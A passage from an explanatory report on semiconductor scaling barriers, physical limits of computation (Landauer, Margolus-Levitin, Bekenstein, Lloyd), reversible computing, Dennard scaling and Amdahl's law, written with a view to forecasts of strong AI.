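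Large numbers of transistors make this worse, because a chip may fail if even one transistor deviates too far from its design. With an average of 100 dopants per transistor, a chip with ten million transistors should contain about twenty that have 150 or more. Designers can leave a margin for these, but doing so makes the chip slower or increases its power use, and the margin has to grow with every generation. Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002), in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, feared that variation between transistors would make it prohibitively expensive to produce chips with no faulty transistors. They suggested including spare parts and circuits that repair themselves.

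Manufacturers solved most of the problem by changing the shape of the transistor. In the traditional flat design, the gate sits on top of the silicon and has little influence deeper down, so dopants are needed to stop current from leaking underneath. In a FinFET, the silicon stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. Because no part of the fin is far from the gate, the gate can shut off the current with few or no dopants in the fin, which reduces or eliminates the variation caused by their random number.

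The 2001 ITRS named the FinFET as a candidate and expected it in manufacturing by about 2007, but Intel began selling processors with it in 2012. In the newest transistors, the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on all four sides. Random variation persists because fin edges are rough and the gate metal consists of irregular grains, but it no longer follows the curve that worried Packan.

### Wires that get slower

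Smaller transistors switch faster, but thinner wires carry signals more slowly. A wire's delay is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance. If the width and height of a wire are halved, its cross-section falls to a quarter and its resistance per millimetre quadruples, while its capacitance per millimetre hardly changes. What happens next depends on the length:

- A short wire between neighbouring transistors also becomes half as long. Its total resistance doubles, its total capacitance halves, and its delay stays the same.
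- A wire that crosses the whole chip keeps its length, so its delay quadruples.

If the transistors meanwhile become twice as fast, the long wire is eight times slower relative to them than before.

The 1999 ITRS reported that some companies were already making chips with copper wires instead of aluminium ones and had begun to put insulators with a lower κ between them. Wires need a low capacitance, unlike the gate, which needs a high one. Copper has about 37 percent less resistance than aluminium, and an insulator with a κ of 3 instead of 4 reduces capacitance by a quarter. Together they cut the delay roughly in half. For long wires, this offset about one generation of shrinking, because each generation reduces a wire's width and height to 70 percent of their former size, which doubles the delay of a long wire.

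The roadmap was more optimistic, projecting that copper and better insulators would suffice for many generations. Below 50 nanometres, it considered sending signals by light or cooling the wires with liquid nitrogen. Neither was necessary, mainly because designers found ways to use slow wires. They added layers of wiring and kept the upper ones thick, so that long-distance signals could travel in wide wires. They also placed amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow in proportion to the length instead of its square. Allan and colleagues also expected designers to divide processors into several smaller cores, partly because signals inside a small core travel only short distances. They projected ten layers of wiring for 2016, which advanced processors had exceeded by then.

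Wiring is the clearest example among these barriers of one that chip makers have adapted to but not overcome. Copper conducts worse in very thin wires because electrons scatter off the surfaces, and silver, the only metal that conducts better in bulk, is better by just a few percent.

### The memory wall

Another warning concerned the connection between the processor and its memory. Main memory consists of separate chips of a type called DRAM, which store a great deal of data cheaply but respond slowly. A processor therefore keeps copies of some data in a cache, a small, fast memory of its own. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, used a standard formula for the average time that the processor needs to get a piece of data:

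t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Here p is the probability that the data is in the cache, t_c is the time to read the cache, and t_m is the time to read DRAM.

If a cache access takes one cycle (one tick of the processor's clock), a DRAM access takes 100, and the cache holds the data for 99 percent of requests, the average access takes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or 1.99 cycles. If the processor and cache become twice as fast but the DRAM stays the same, a DRAM access takes 200 of the new, shorter cycles. The average is then 2.99 new cycles, or about 1.5 old ones, so doubling the speed reduces the average access time by only a quarter. Even with an infinitely fast processor and cache, the average would be one old cycle, because 1 percent of requests would still go to DRAM.

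Wulf and McKee then asked how quickly this would become a problem. They assumed that processors were improving by 80 percent a year and DRAM by 7 percent, and that a DRAM access took four cycles at the time. They also assumed a perfect cache, which misses only when a program requests data for the first time, and put these "compulsory misses" at 1 percent of requests.

| Year | Cycles per DRAM access (implied) | Average cycles per access |
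|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.52 |
| 2005 | 726 | 8.25 |
| 2010 | 9,780 | 98.8 |

At least one instruction in five refers to memory. Once the average access takes more than five cycles, the processor spends its time waiting for memory, and a faster processor would not finish a program any sooner. On these assumptions, that would happen in about 2004. A better cache, one that served 99.8 percent of requests, would delay it by only three years.

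The web page *The Memory Wall Fallacy* objects mainly that Wulf and McKee's central argument treats the probability of a miss as fixed, and it also denies that compulsory misses are inevitable. Arithmetic supports the first objection. If a processor makes a billion requests per second and 1 percent are for data it has never touched, it will have touched every item in a memory of a billion items in less than two minutes. Programs that run for longer must be reusing data, so their compulsory misses become rarer. But real caches are far from perfect, and most of their misses occur because the program needs more data than the cache can hold. The objection therefore refutes the proof that caches can't help, but the gap between processor and memory speeds remains.

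A DRAM access on a modern processor takes a few hundred cycles, far fewer than the 9,780 that the worst forecasts implied for 2010, mostly because processors did not keep improving by 80 percent a year. Designers dealt with the remaining gap by adding several levels of cache, fetching data before the program needs it, and letting the processor do other work while it waits. Some moved the circuits that control the memory onto the processor, a change that Allan and colleagues had reported by 2002. Wulf and McKee had also wondered whether the program could manage a small, fast memory, and graphics processors later worked in roughly this way.

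None of this made DRAM respond much faster, so chip makers worked around the memory wall without removing it. The workarounds do well when a program uses the same data repeatedly or in a predictable order, and badly when it has to go through a large amount of data once. Much of the work that AI chips do today is of the second kind.

### What a factory costs

Rising costs could limit progress even if engineers solved every technical problem. Moravec reports that in 1996 the press thought the cost of a new chip factory was approaching "a prohibitive billion dollars", and a year or two later Bostrom put it at over two billion. The 2001 roadmap said that most people in the industry found it hard to imagine affording another fifteen years of such increases.

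Moravec answered that cheaper factories could make the same chips, but in smaller quantities and at a higher cost per chip. Companies built huge factories because a large, competitive market rewarded them for it, so he took the high price as a sign of success. This is a fair reply to the claim that a billion dollars is prohibitive, because buyers care about the cost of each transistor. A factory that costs twice as much but makes three times as many transistors cuts the factory cost per transistor by a third.

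Projections of the cost per transistor were fairly encouraging. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) used the roadmap to project costs to 2014. He expected each square centimetre of chip to become gradually more expensive but to hold so many more transistors that the cost of each would fall about 18 percent a year, halving every three and a half years. Allan and colleagues projected a faster decline, from 97 millionths of a cent per transistor in 2001 to 0.54 millionths in 2016, or a halving every two years. Both declines are slower than the halving every 18 months that many forecasts of strong AI assumed, although cheaper transistors are not the only source of cheaper computing.

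The industry did find the money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips to order, planned in 2024 to spend over $65 billion on three factories in Arizona. In March 2025 it raised the planned total to $165 billion, adding three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. The first three factories work out at about $22 billion each, so a leading factory costs roughly ten times what Bostrom reported. The rise is steep, but if the cost had doubled every four years, as in the rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, it would have passed $200 billion by 2024.

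Manufacturers also hoped to save money with larger wafers, because many steps cost about the same for a wafer of any size. The 2001 roadmap discussed a move from 300 to 450 millimetres, which would have given each wafer 2.25 times the area, but expressed doubt that anyone could grow such large crystals economically. The industry eventually gave up on the idea, and factories still use 300-millimetre wafers.

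The biggest change was that far fewer companies could keep up. Around 2001 about two dozen made chips with the most advanced process of the day, and by 2025 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel did. In 1998 Moravec described the industry as "a battle of titans driving down costs to the users". With only three companies left, one of them dominant, competition is less certain to bring prices down than it was then.

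TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025, and Intel started making processors with its comparable 18A process the same year. Both use gates that surround the silicon on all sides. The 2001 roadmap named each generation after the half-pitch of memory chips, but the names are no longer measurements. The closest wires on the newest processors are still about 20 nanometres or more apart from centre to centre, which is a half-pitch of about 10 nanometres or more. Extending Moore's law from the names would therefore overestimate how much transistors have shrunk.

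### Who designs a billion transistors?

Many in the industry shared Vinge's worry that progress would stall in the early 2000s unless somebody automated chip design. According to a summary by Allan and colleagues, the main message of the 2001 roadmap was that the cost of design was the greatest threat to the industry's growth. A new processor took thousands of engineer-years and still reached the market with hundreds of bugs. Preparing a factory to make a new chip cost about $1 million, while designing the chip routinely cost tens of millions. The number of transistors that fit on a chip was growing faster than designers' ability to use them well. Processor projects had two engineers checking the design for every one creating it.

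But the best evidence against Vinge comes from the same article, which estimates that designing a low-power chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design methods since 1993. That implies designers had become about 23 times more productive in eight years, doubling their productivity roughly every 21 months, about as fast as chips were growing. The $342 million is hypothetical and comes from people who wanted more investment in design tools, so it may be too high. Even a much smaller gain would show that companies had automated a large part of the work with programs that had nothing like human intelligence.

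Chip makers also avoided some of the design work. Engineers could design one processor core and place many copies of it on a chip, and memory consists almost entirely of repeated parts. Companies also bought ready-made blocks from one another. Some of the difficulty moved into software, which by 2001 accounted for 80 percent of the cost of developing devices with built-in computers. A chip with a thousand identical parts is not much harder to understand than one of those parts, whereas Vinge assumed that a chip with a thousand times more transistors would be much harder to understand, perhaps a thousand times harder.

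Processor speeds did begin to level off shortly after 2003, close to the date he gave. The cause was heat and voltages that could no longer be lowered, rather than the shortage of design ideas he had expected.

### How good were the warnings?

The roadmap's predictions of what the industry would need were on the whole good, and its dates were somewhat early:

| Expected in 2001 | Expected date | What happened |
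|---|---|---|
| A new gate insulator | about 2005 | 2007 |
| FinFETs or similar transistors | about 2007 | 2012 |
| Half-pitch of 22 nanometres | 2016 | roughly on time |
| Gates 9 nanometres long | 2016 | about 20 nanometres |
| Processors at 28.8 GHz | 2016 | a little over 4 GHz |

The warnings about tunnelling, dopants and light were correct for the transistors engineers were making at the time. Nobody ever made a good transistor with half a nanometre of silicon dioxide or printed 10-nanometre lines with a single exposure of 193-nanometre light. The people who concluded that chips would stop improving wrongly assumed that the next transistor would be a smaller copy of the last. Wulf and McKee wrote that every prediction in the previous thirty years that computers would stop improving had been wrong because it rested on an unstated assumption that later events overturned. They added that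 their own prediction was "probably wrong too".

Optimists also had trouble predicting which technology would come next. Moravec hoped for wave-based components, namely quantum dots and single-electron transistors. He expected them to work at room temperature once they were about 10 nanometres in size, and to offer a thousand times the density of the chips of 1998. Chip makers did find a way to keep shrinking components, as he had predicted, but they got near 10 nanometres with a silicon transistor of a new shape, which quantum dots never replaced.

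This record gives some reason to expect that chip makers will escape the next barrier too, but two escapes by one industry, working on one kind of device, are a small sample. They succeeded partly because, in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, laboratories were already working on the eventual solution when the warnings appeared. Researchers had been studying new insulators since the mid-1990s, and the roadmap named FinFETs a decade before anyone sold them. To judge a new warning, it therefore helps to know whether a plausible replacement already exists in a laboratory and whether somebody can afford to develop it. If both are true, the record suggests that the replacement will arrive, possibly five years late, but if neither is, past escapes are weak evidence that chip makers will succeed again.

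Several of the ways chip makers got past these limits also can't be repeated. The gate once covered one side of the silicon, then three, and now covers all four. Chip makers have already replaced aluminium with copper. Moore made a similar point in 1975, when he noticed that chips had little wasted space left to remove. New ideas may replace the old ones, as they did after 1975, but fewer known options remain for improving the flat silicon chip than in 1999.

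The last row of the table matters most for forecasts of strong AI. The industry got past the red brick wall in the sense that it kept fitting more transistors on a chip, which is what Moore's original law describes. But it missed its target for clock speed by a factor of about seven.

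## 1961–2001: the limits that physics sets on any computer

Between 1961 and 2001, researchers calculated the least energy, time and space that a computer needs. These physical limits apply to every design, unlike the limits that chip makers feared in 1999. The results give a rough idea of how long an exponential trend could continue before it reached a physical limit.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

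In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, asked whether a computer has to produce heat. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two neighbouring valleys, one for 0 and one for 1. Suppose an operator has to set the bit to 1. If she knows that the particle is in the 0 valley, she can push it over the hill and recover all the energy of the push by slowing it down on the far side. If she knows that it is already in the 1 valley, she does nothing.

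A computer normally applies the same push whatever the bit's value. Without friction, no single push can leave the particle at rest in the 1 valley whether it started as a 0 or a 1. If one could, running the process backwards would take a particle from a single starting point to two different places, which the laws of mechanics don't allow. The device therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

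The minimum amount follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit reduces two possible states to one and lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much:

heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A computer that erased 10^17 bits a second, one for each operation in Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, would have to give off only 0.3 milliwatts of heat. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the minimum would be 0.3 watts, while a brain uses about 20 watts. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy per bit, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves.

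Von Neumann had suggested that every logical operation releases about this much heat. Landauer attributed the heat to operations that lose information, meaning that the output doesn't determine the inputs. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it loses nothing. AND gives 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be determined from a 0. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit by measuring the heat released when they erased a bit. The bit was held by a microscopic bead in a laser trap with two valleys, much like the system Landauer had pictured.

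### How fast a given amount of energy can compute

Computing also takes time, because a quantum system with little energy changes slowly. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved in the 1990s that a system needs at least h/4E to move from one state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. Here h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. If each such change counts as an operation, and ħ stands for h/2π, then

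operations per second ≤ 2E / πħ

One joule allows up to 6 × 10^33 operations a second if the system flips back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can run only half as fast, so Margolus and Levitin give the limit as about 3 × 10^33. Dividing the energy among more components leaves the total unchanged, because each component then runs more slowly.

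For 10^17 operations a second, the formula requires 1.7 × 10^-17 joules, about the energy of forty photons of visible light. The computer has to keep this energy in the parts that do the computing, but it doesn't have to use it up.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't quite prove that energy limits computing speed. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) described quantum systems whose computing speed grows without limit relative to their energy as the number of steps increases. He concluded that proving a speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely a computer can store information and how fast signals can travel, a point repeated in the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017). Physics limits both information density and signal speed.

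### How much information fits in a given space

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on information from a thought experiment about black holes. If an object could contain too much entropy for its size and energy, dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law forbids. For an object that fits inside a sphere of radius R and has total energy E, including the energy of its mass, the Bekenstein bound is

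bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. A brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms and would fit in a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, so the bound allows it about 2.7 × 10^42 bits. Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory was about 10^15 bits, smaller by a factor of more than 10^27.

Only a black hole is known to reach the Bekenstein bound, and other estimates of the limit on storage are much lower. In *Physical Limits of Computing*, Frank reports Warren Smith's calculation that 1,000 kilograms of light in a one-cubic-metre box could hold 6 × 10^34 bits. That is 60,000 bits in the volume of a small atom, so memory will reach engineering limits long before this one.

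### The delay across a machine

No signal travels faster than light, so a signal needs at least

delay = d / c

to cross a machine of width d. That is a third of a nanosecond for 10 centimetres and 100 nanoseconds for a hall 30 metres wide. A processor with a 3 GHz clock completes one cycle in the first case and 300 in the second. Signals in wires and optical fibres are slower than light in empty space, so the real delays are longer.

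This limit matters most for calculations in which every step depends on results from the far side of the machine. A computer 30 metres wide could do at most ten million such steps a second. A brain is much slower, because even its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres a second and need a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a building could exchange signals between its parts much faster than a brain does. Designers who need more speed than one chip offers can use many chips, but the speed of light limits how much this helps with a calculation that can't be divided into parallel parts.

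### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd combined these ideas to work out what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules. The Margolus–Levitin formula then allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd estimated the memory at about 2 × 10^31 bits by calculating how many states the same energy would have as radiation filling the litre. Smith's calculation agrees fairly well, giving about three times as many bits at the same energy density.

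Nobody could use this laptop, because to reach the limit it would have to convert all its matter into energy, and it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at more than half a billion degrees. It would also make errors and have to remove them as heat. Lloyd calculated that even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing them would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

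His figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram has about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations a second, the kilogram would perform 10^40 operations a second. Small quantum computers already stored bits on single nuclei and atoms, so the density isn't fanciful, although reading and controlling 10^25 of them would be a separate problem.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 was 128 doublings short of the ultimate laptop. Computers would reach that limit in about 2190 at 18 months per doubling, or about 2254 at two years. The limit for ordinary matter was 92 doublings away, which gives 2136 or 2182 at the same rates. The gap per kilogram is wider, because the supercomputer weighed many tonnes. Lloyd estimated that it would take about 250 years to get from an ordinary computer to the ultimate laptop, and thought it highly unlikely that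 the trend would last that long. Reaching Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's computing power required only 16 doublings from the 1997 supercomputer.

### Meindl's limits for silicon

The limits for silicon transistors are much closer. In 2001 the electrical engineer James Meindl and two colleagues published *Limits on Silicon Nanoelectronics for Terascale Integration*, which considered limits at five levels: fundamental physics, the material, the transistor, the circuit and the whole system. Each level adds restrictions to those of the level before. For example, the laws of physics alone allow a switch to use as little energy as kT ln 2, but a silicon switch is also limited by the speed at which charge moves through silicon.

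"Limits on Silicon Nanoelectronics for Terascale Integration" (2001) concluded that a chip could hold more than a trillion transistors. Each transistor would need a gate on two sides, a channel about 10 nanometres long, silicon about 3 nanometres thick and an insulating layer of about 1 nanometre. The paper predicted that the wires would be a major difficulty. Intel's Pentium 4, released in late 2000, had 42 million transistors, so a trillion was 14 or 15 doublings away. Doubling every 18 to 24 months would have reached it between about 2022 and 2030.

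Meindl had also calculated the lowest voltage at which a silicon logic circuit can still distinguish 0 from 1, about 0.036 volts at room temperature. Modern processors use around 0.7 volts. Because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, each switching operation uses several hundred times more energy than it would at the minimum. Designers keep the voltage high because a circuit near the minimum would be slow and prone to errors.

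By 2026 the industry had come fairly close to Meindl's number. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip, has two pieces of silicon with about 104 billion transistors each, so each piece is a little over three doublings short of a trillion. Meindl's limits were therefore near enough to affect forecasts of strong AI in the 2020s, while Lloyd's are little help in predicting how long silicon can keep improving.

### Computing without erasing

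A computer can avoid the Landauer limit if it never erases anything, an approach called reversible computing. A reversible version of AND, for instance, keeps both inputs and puts the answer in a third bit, so the output is enough to work out the inputs.

Landauer considered this in 1961 and doubted that it would be useful. Every step would leave behind extra bits, and a long program would fill the memory with them. The machine would also need a supply of bits set to zero, and setting them to zero erases information.

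Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the memory without erasing it. His machine records a history of its steps. When it finishes, it copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the history and the working to their original state. This works because the machine can reconstruct the history from the program and the input, which it couldn't do with random data. Landauer later accepted the conclusion. *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985), which he wrote with Bennett for Scientific American, reports that there seems to be no minimum energy per logic step.

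Bennett's method takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation and needs enough memory to store the history. His later versions clear the history in stages, which saves memory but repeats some of the work.

An electronic version also has to run slowly. An ordinary circuit charges a wire by connecting it abruptly to the power supply, which wastes about ½CV² as heat, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, much longer than RC, the loss is only about

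(RC / t) × CV²

where R is the resistance. Engineers call this adiabatic charging. A circuit that takes ten times as long loses a tenth as much energy per operation, and the power supply can recover the rest. Keeping the total speed the same then requires ten times as many circuits. Reversible computing therefore saves electricity but needs more chips, and it pays only where chips are cheap and electricity or cooling is expensive. Transistors also leak current all the time, so beyond a certain point slowing down wastes more energy than it saves.

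Errors set a further minimum because even a reversible computer has to erase the random bits they produce, as Reilly and Lloyd (2025) point out in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. If one operation in a million goes wrong, their formula gives about 2 × 10^-5 bits of erasure per operation, which is 50,000 times less than erasing one bit per operation.

Researchers have built small reversible circuits since the 1980s. In the 1990s a group at MIT that included Michael Frank made several test chips, including Pendulum, a processor whose instructions can run backwards. Vaire Computing, a start-up that Frank later joined, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy that its circuits would normally waste. Quantum computers also use reversible operations, but their refrigeration and control equipment uses far more energy than those operations save. As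 of 2026 no reversible processor competes with conventional ones, so in practice computers still dissipate energy for every bit they erase.

### Energy per operation

In practice, computers use far more energy than the Landauer limit. The figures in the table are power divided by speed, and they depend heavily on what counts as one operation. The figure for the brain assumes a power of 20 watts.

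| System | What counts as one operation | Operations per second | Joules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 (about 850 kilowatts) | 64-bit floating-point calculation | 1.5 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^-7 |
| Nvidia B200 (about 1 kilowatt) | 64-bit floating-point calculation | 4 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^-11 |
| Nvidia B200 | 16-bit floating-point calculation | 2 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^-13 |
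| Brain, Moravec's estimate | equivalent computer instruction | 10^14 | 2 × 10^-13 |
| Brain, Bostrom's estimate | bit arriving at a synapse | 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvins | erasure of one bit | no fixed rate | 2.9 × 10^-21 |

The figures for the B200 are maximum speeds and leave out the rest of the computer, so they somewhat overstate its efficiency. In 64-bit arithmetic it is still about 20,000 times more efficient than ASCI Red. Modern AI mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and for those the improvement is more than a millionfold.

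The B200 uses about twice as much energy per operation as the brain if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed is right, and about 2,000 times as much if Bostrom's upper estimate is right. The uncertainty comes entirely from these estimates, since the power consumption of both the chip and the brain is well known.

Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and discarding them erases at most 32 bits, for which the Landauer limit is about 9 × 10^-20 joules. The B200 uses several million times that much energy. One reason is that a single calculation involves thousands of transistors, and Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor loses about 10^-16 joules per logical operation, tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit for one bit. Moving data along wires and to and from memory uses much of the rest.

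### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, disagree about how much more efficient than the brain a computer could be. Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, and Cannell answered that it is within one or two. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could become a million times more efficient after it matches the brain, and strong AI might improve very quickly. Cannell's estimate implies that computers will match the brain's efficiency only near the end of Moore's law and have little room to improve afterwards.

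Cannell argued that kT ln 2 is far too low for a working brain. A switch that used so little energy would be too unreliable to use, and he put the minimum for a reliable one at about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), some 50 times more. He also argued that a synapse does something closer to multiplying numbers than flipping a bit. It represents numbers by amounts of charge, and matching the precision of an 8-bit number takes so many charged particles that one multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts. Signals also lose energy along every stretch of nerve fibre or wire.

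An online reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes each step. A reliable bit needs a large amount of energy to hold its value, but a computer can in principle recover most of it and lose only kT ln 2. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 19,000 times less than Cannell's figure, and nothing in physics requires the analogue method. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement. In the reply's example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

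Cannell responded that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose all the energy of each bit and send signals through ordinary wires. He agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He doubted that reversible computers would be practical soon and described the field as more or less one researcher, Frank, with some students.

The reply is right about thermodynamics. The concession matters because Cannell's argument had drawn much of its force from sounding like a law of nature, when he had described what this report calls an engineering limit. By a rough calculation, if the brain handles 10^15 synaptic signals a second on 20 watts, each signal uses 2 × 10^-14 joules. That is about seven million times the Landauer limit for one bit, but only about 20 times Cannell's minimum for an analogue multiplication. Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude and Cannell's one or two can therefore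 both fit the same brain, because they are measured against different limits.

Cannell may still be right that conventional chips can't do a synapse's work using much less energy than a synapse does. But his argument, like Merkle's energy estimate, doesn't show how many signals an intelligent system needs. Energy efficiency also matters less for a machine than it did in the evolution of brains, because a machine doesn't have to find its own food. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would use about $17,500 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than many people earn.

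### Brains are possible, endless growth is not

None of these limits can rule out a machine with human ability. Unless Penrose was right that the brain does something no algorithm can, a law that applies to every computer also applies to the brain, which runs on 20 watts and weighs 1.5 kilograms. This doesn't show that silicon can be equally efficient, but a computer can make up for a good deal of inefficiency with a larger power supply.

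Physical limits would eventually stop exponential growth in computing. If the energy per calculation halved every two years, a successor to the B200 would reach the Landauer limit for 16-bit multiplication after about 22 halvings, or 44 years. From then on, a conventional computer could get faster only by using more power. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, could power 6 × 10^37 bit erasures a second at room temperature. At one erasure per operation, that is 85 doublings beyond the supercomputer of 1997, which would take until about 2125 if speed doubled every 18 months. Reversible computers could go further, but they would still face limits on energy, density and signal speed.

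Kurzweil was therefore right that a new technology could continue the trend after silicon, but no series of technologies could continue it forever. The physical limits were too remote to matter for forecasts of strong AI in the 2020s. A sceptic who expected computers to fall short of the brain had to show that engineering problems or a lack of money or ideas would stop progress first.

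## Since 2003: processors stop getting faster and growth comes from elsewhere

After about 2004, processors nearly stopped getting faster. Transistors kept shrinking, but chip makers could no longer run them much faster without overheating the chip. Computing power still grew, mostly because companies used more processors at once, designed chips for AI and spent far more money.

### Dennard scaling

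In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making a chip hotter. Each time a transistor charges and discharges a wire, it turns about CV² of energy into heat, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. If it does this f times a second, its power is

P = CV²f

Suppose that engineers reduce every length in the transistor to 70 percent, and the voltage as well:

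- The capacitance depends on area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls to 0.7² / 0.7, or 70 percent.
- The square of the voltage falls to 49 percent.
- Charge has less far to travel, so the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often.

Multiplying these (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4) gives about 0.5, so each transistor uses about half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and give off no more heat. Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling.

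If the voltage stays the same, each smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the area. The heat per square millimetre then doubles with every generation and is 16 times as high after four. Even if designers keep the clock speed constant, the heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation.

The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor that is switched off still passes a little current, since heat gives some electrons enough energy to get over the barrier between its contacts. This leakage is separate from the tunnelling through the gate insulator, which the hafnium compounds reduced. Raising the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on, makes the barrier higher. At room temperature, reducing the leakage tenfold requires raising the threshold by at least 60 millivolts, and in the flat transistors of 2003 it took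 80 to 100. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt therefore increased the leakage at least tenfold. The 60-millivolt minimum depends on temperature and doesn't shrink with the transistor.

Designers had to stop lowering the threshold, and the supply voltage must stay well above the threshold for a transistor to switch quickly. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts around 1990 to about 1.4 in 2003, but took another two decades to reach 0.7. That is still about 20 times the minimum that Meindl calculated for silicon logic, so the end of Dennard scaling was an engineering limit. Tunnelling switches can in principle beat the 60-millivolt rule, but nobody has made one fast enough to replace the ordinary transistor.

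### The clock-speed record

Intel's first Pentium ran at 60 MHz in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in November 2004. That is a 63-fold increase, or a doubling about every 23 months. Intel had planned a 4 GHz version but cancelled it in October 2004. By 2024 its fastest desktop processor could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the 2004 speed.

Clock speeds stalled around 2004 because chip makers had no affordable way to remove the heat. A 2023 essay in Asterisk is nearly right that speeds have been flat since 2004, but it wrongly attributes this to gates that are "a single molecule wide". The gates of 2004 were tens of nanometres long, and laboratories had already made faster transistors.

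The warnings of the 1990s were only partly right. Trouble came roughly when the industry's experts expected it, but they had worried mostly about making transistors smaller, and their projections show that they didn't expect clock speeds to stall.

The versions of Moore's law also fared differently. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, though more slowly, while the speed of a single processor nearly stopped rising. The price of a transistor may have stopped falling in 2011, according to figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies cited in Asterisk. But computing power per dollar kept growing because designers got more work out of each transistor.

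### Many processors and Amdahl's law

If designers can't make a processor faster, they can put several on one chip, which also saves energy. Suppose a processor runs 15 percent slower and can therefore use 15 percent less voltage. By Dennard's formula, its power falls to 0.85³, or 61 percent, of the original. Two such processors do 1.7 times the work of the original using 1.23 times the power. AMD and Intel began selling desktop chips with two processors, or cores, in 2005.

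The gain depends on how well the work divides. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had pointed this out in 1967. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on n processors and the rest can't, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

If a program takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 5 of those minutes are work that can't be split among processors, 16 processors can do the other 95 minutes of work in about 6. The whole program then takes about 11 minutes, so it runs about 9 times as fast. With 1,000 processors it takes 5.1 minutes. Adding more processors can't bring the time below 5 minutes, so the speedup never exceeds 20.

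| Share that can run in parallel | 16 processors | 1,000 processors | 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 99.9% | 16 times | 500 times | 990 times |
| 99.9999% | 16 times | 999 times | 91,000 times |

Most office programs are in the first row or worse, so the second, fourth and eighth core helped their users less and less.

Neural networks are much closer to the last row. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by the strengths of the connections, called weights, and adds up the products. Doing this for many inputs at once is a matrix multiplication. Multiplying two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers produces about 17 million results, and none of them depends on another, so millions of circuits could work on them at the same time. Each number also takes part in 4,096 multiplications, so the chip can do a lot of arithmetic for every number it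 fetches from memory, which helps with the memory wall. This memory advantage mostly disappears when a chip generates text for one user, because it has to read every weight for each new word and uses each one only once. Companies regain some of the advantage by serving many users together.

Brian, who wrote a sceptical series for the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the release of GPT-4, explains that developers can also divide training by putting different parts of a network on different chips and splitting the data among chips. Some of the work still has to happen in order, because the second layer needs the results of the first and each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The chips also have to exchange results along the way. Asterisk reports that chips in large training runs achieve only 30 to 75 percent of their maximum speed, and that the share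 falls as developers add chips.

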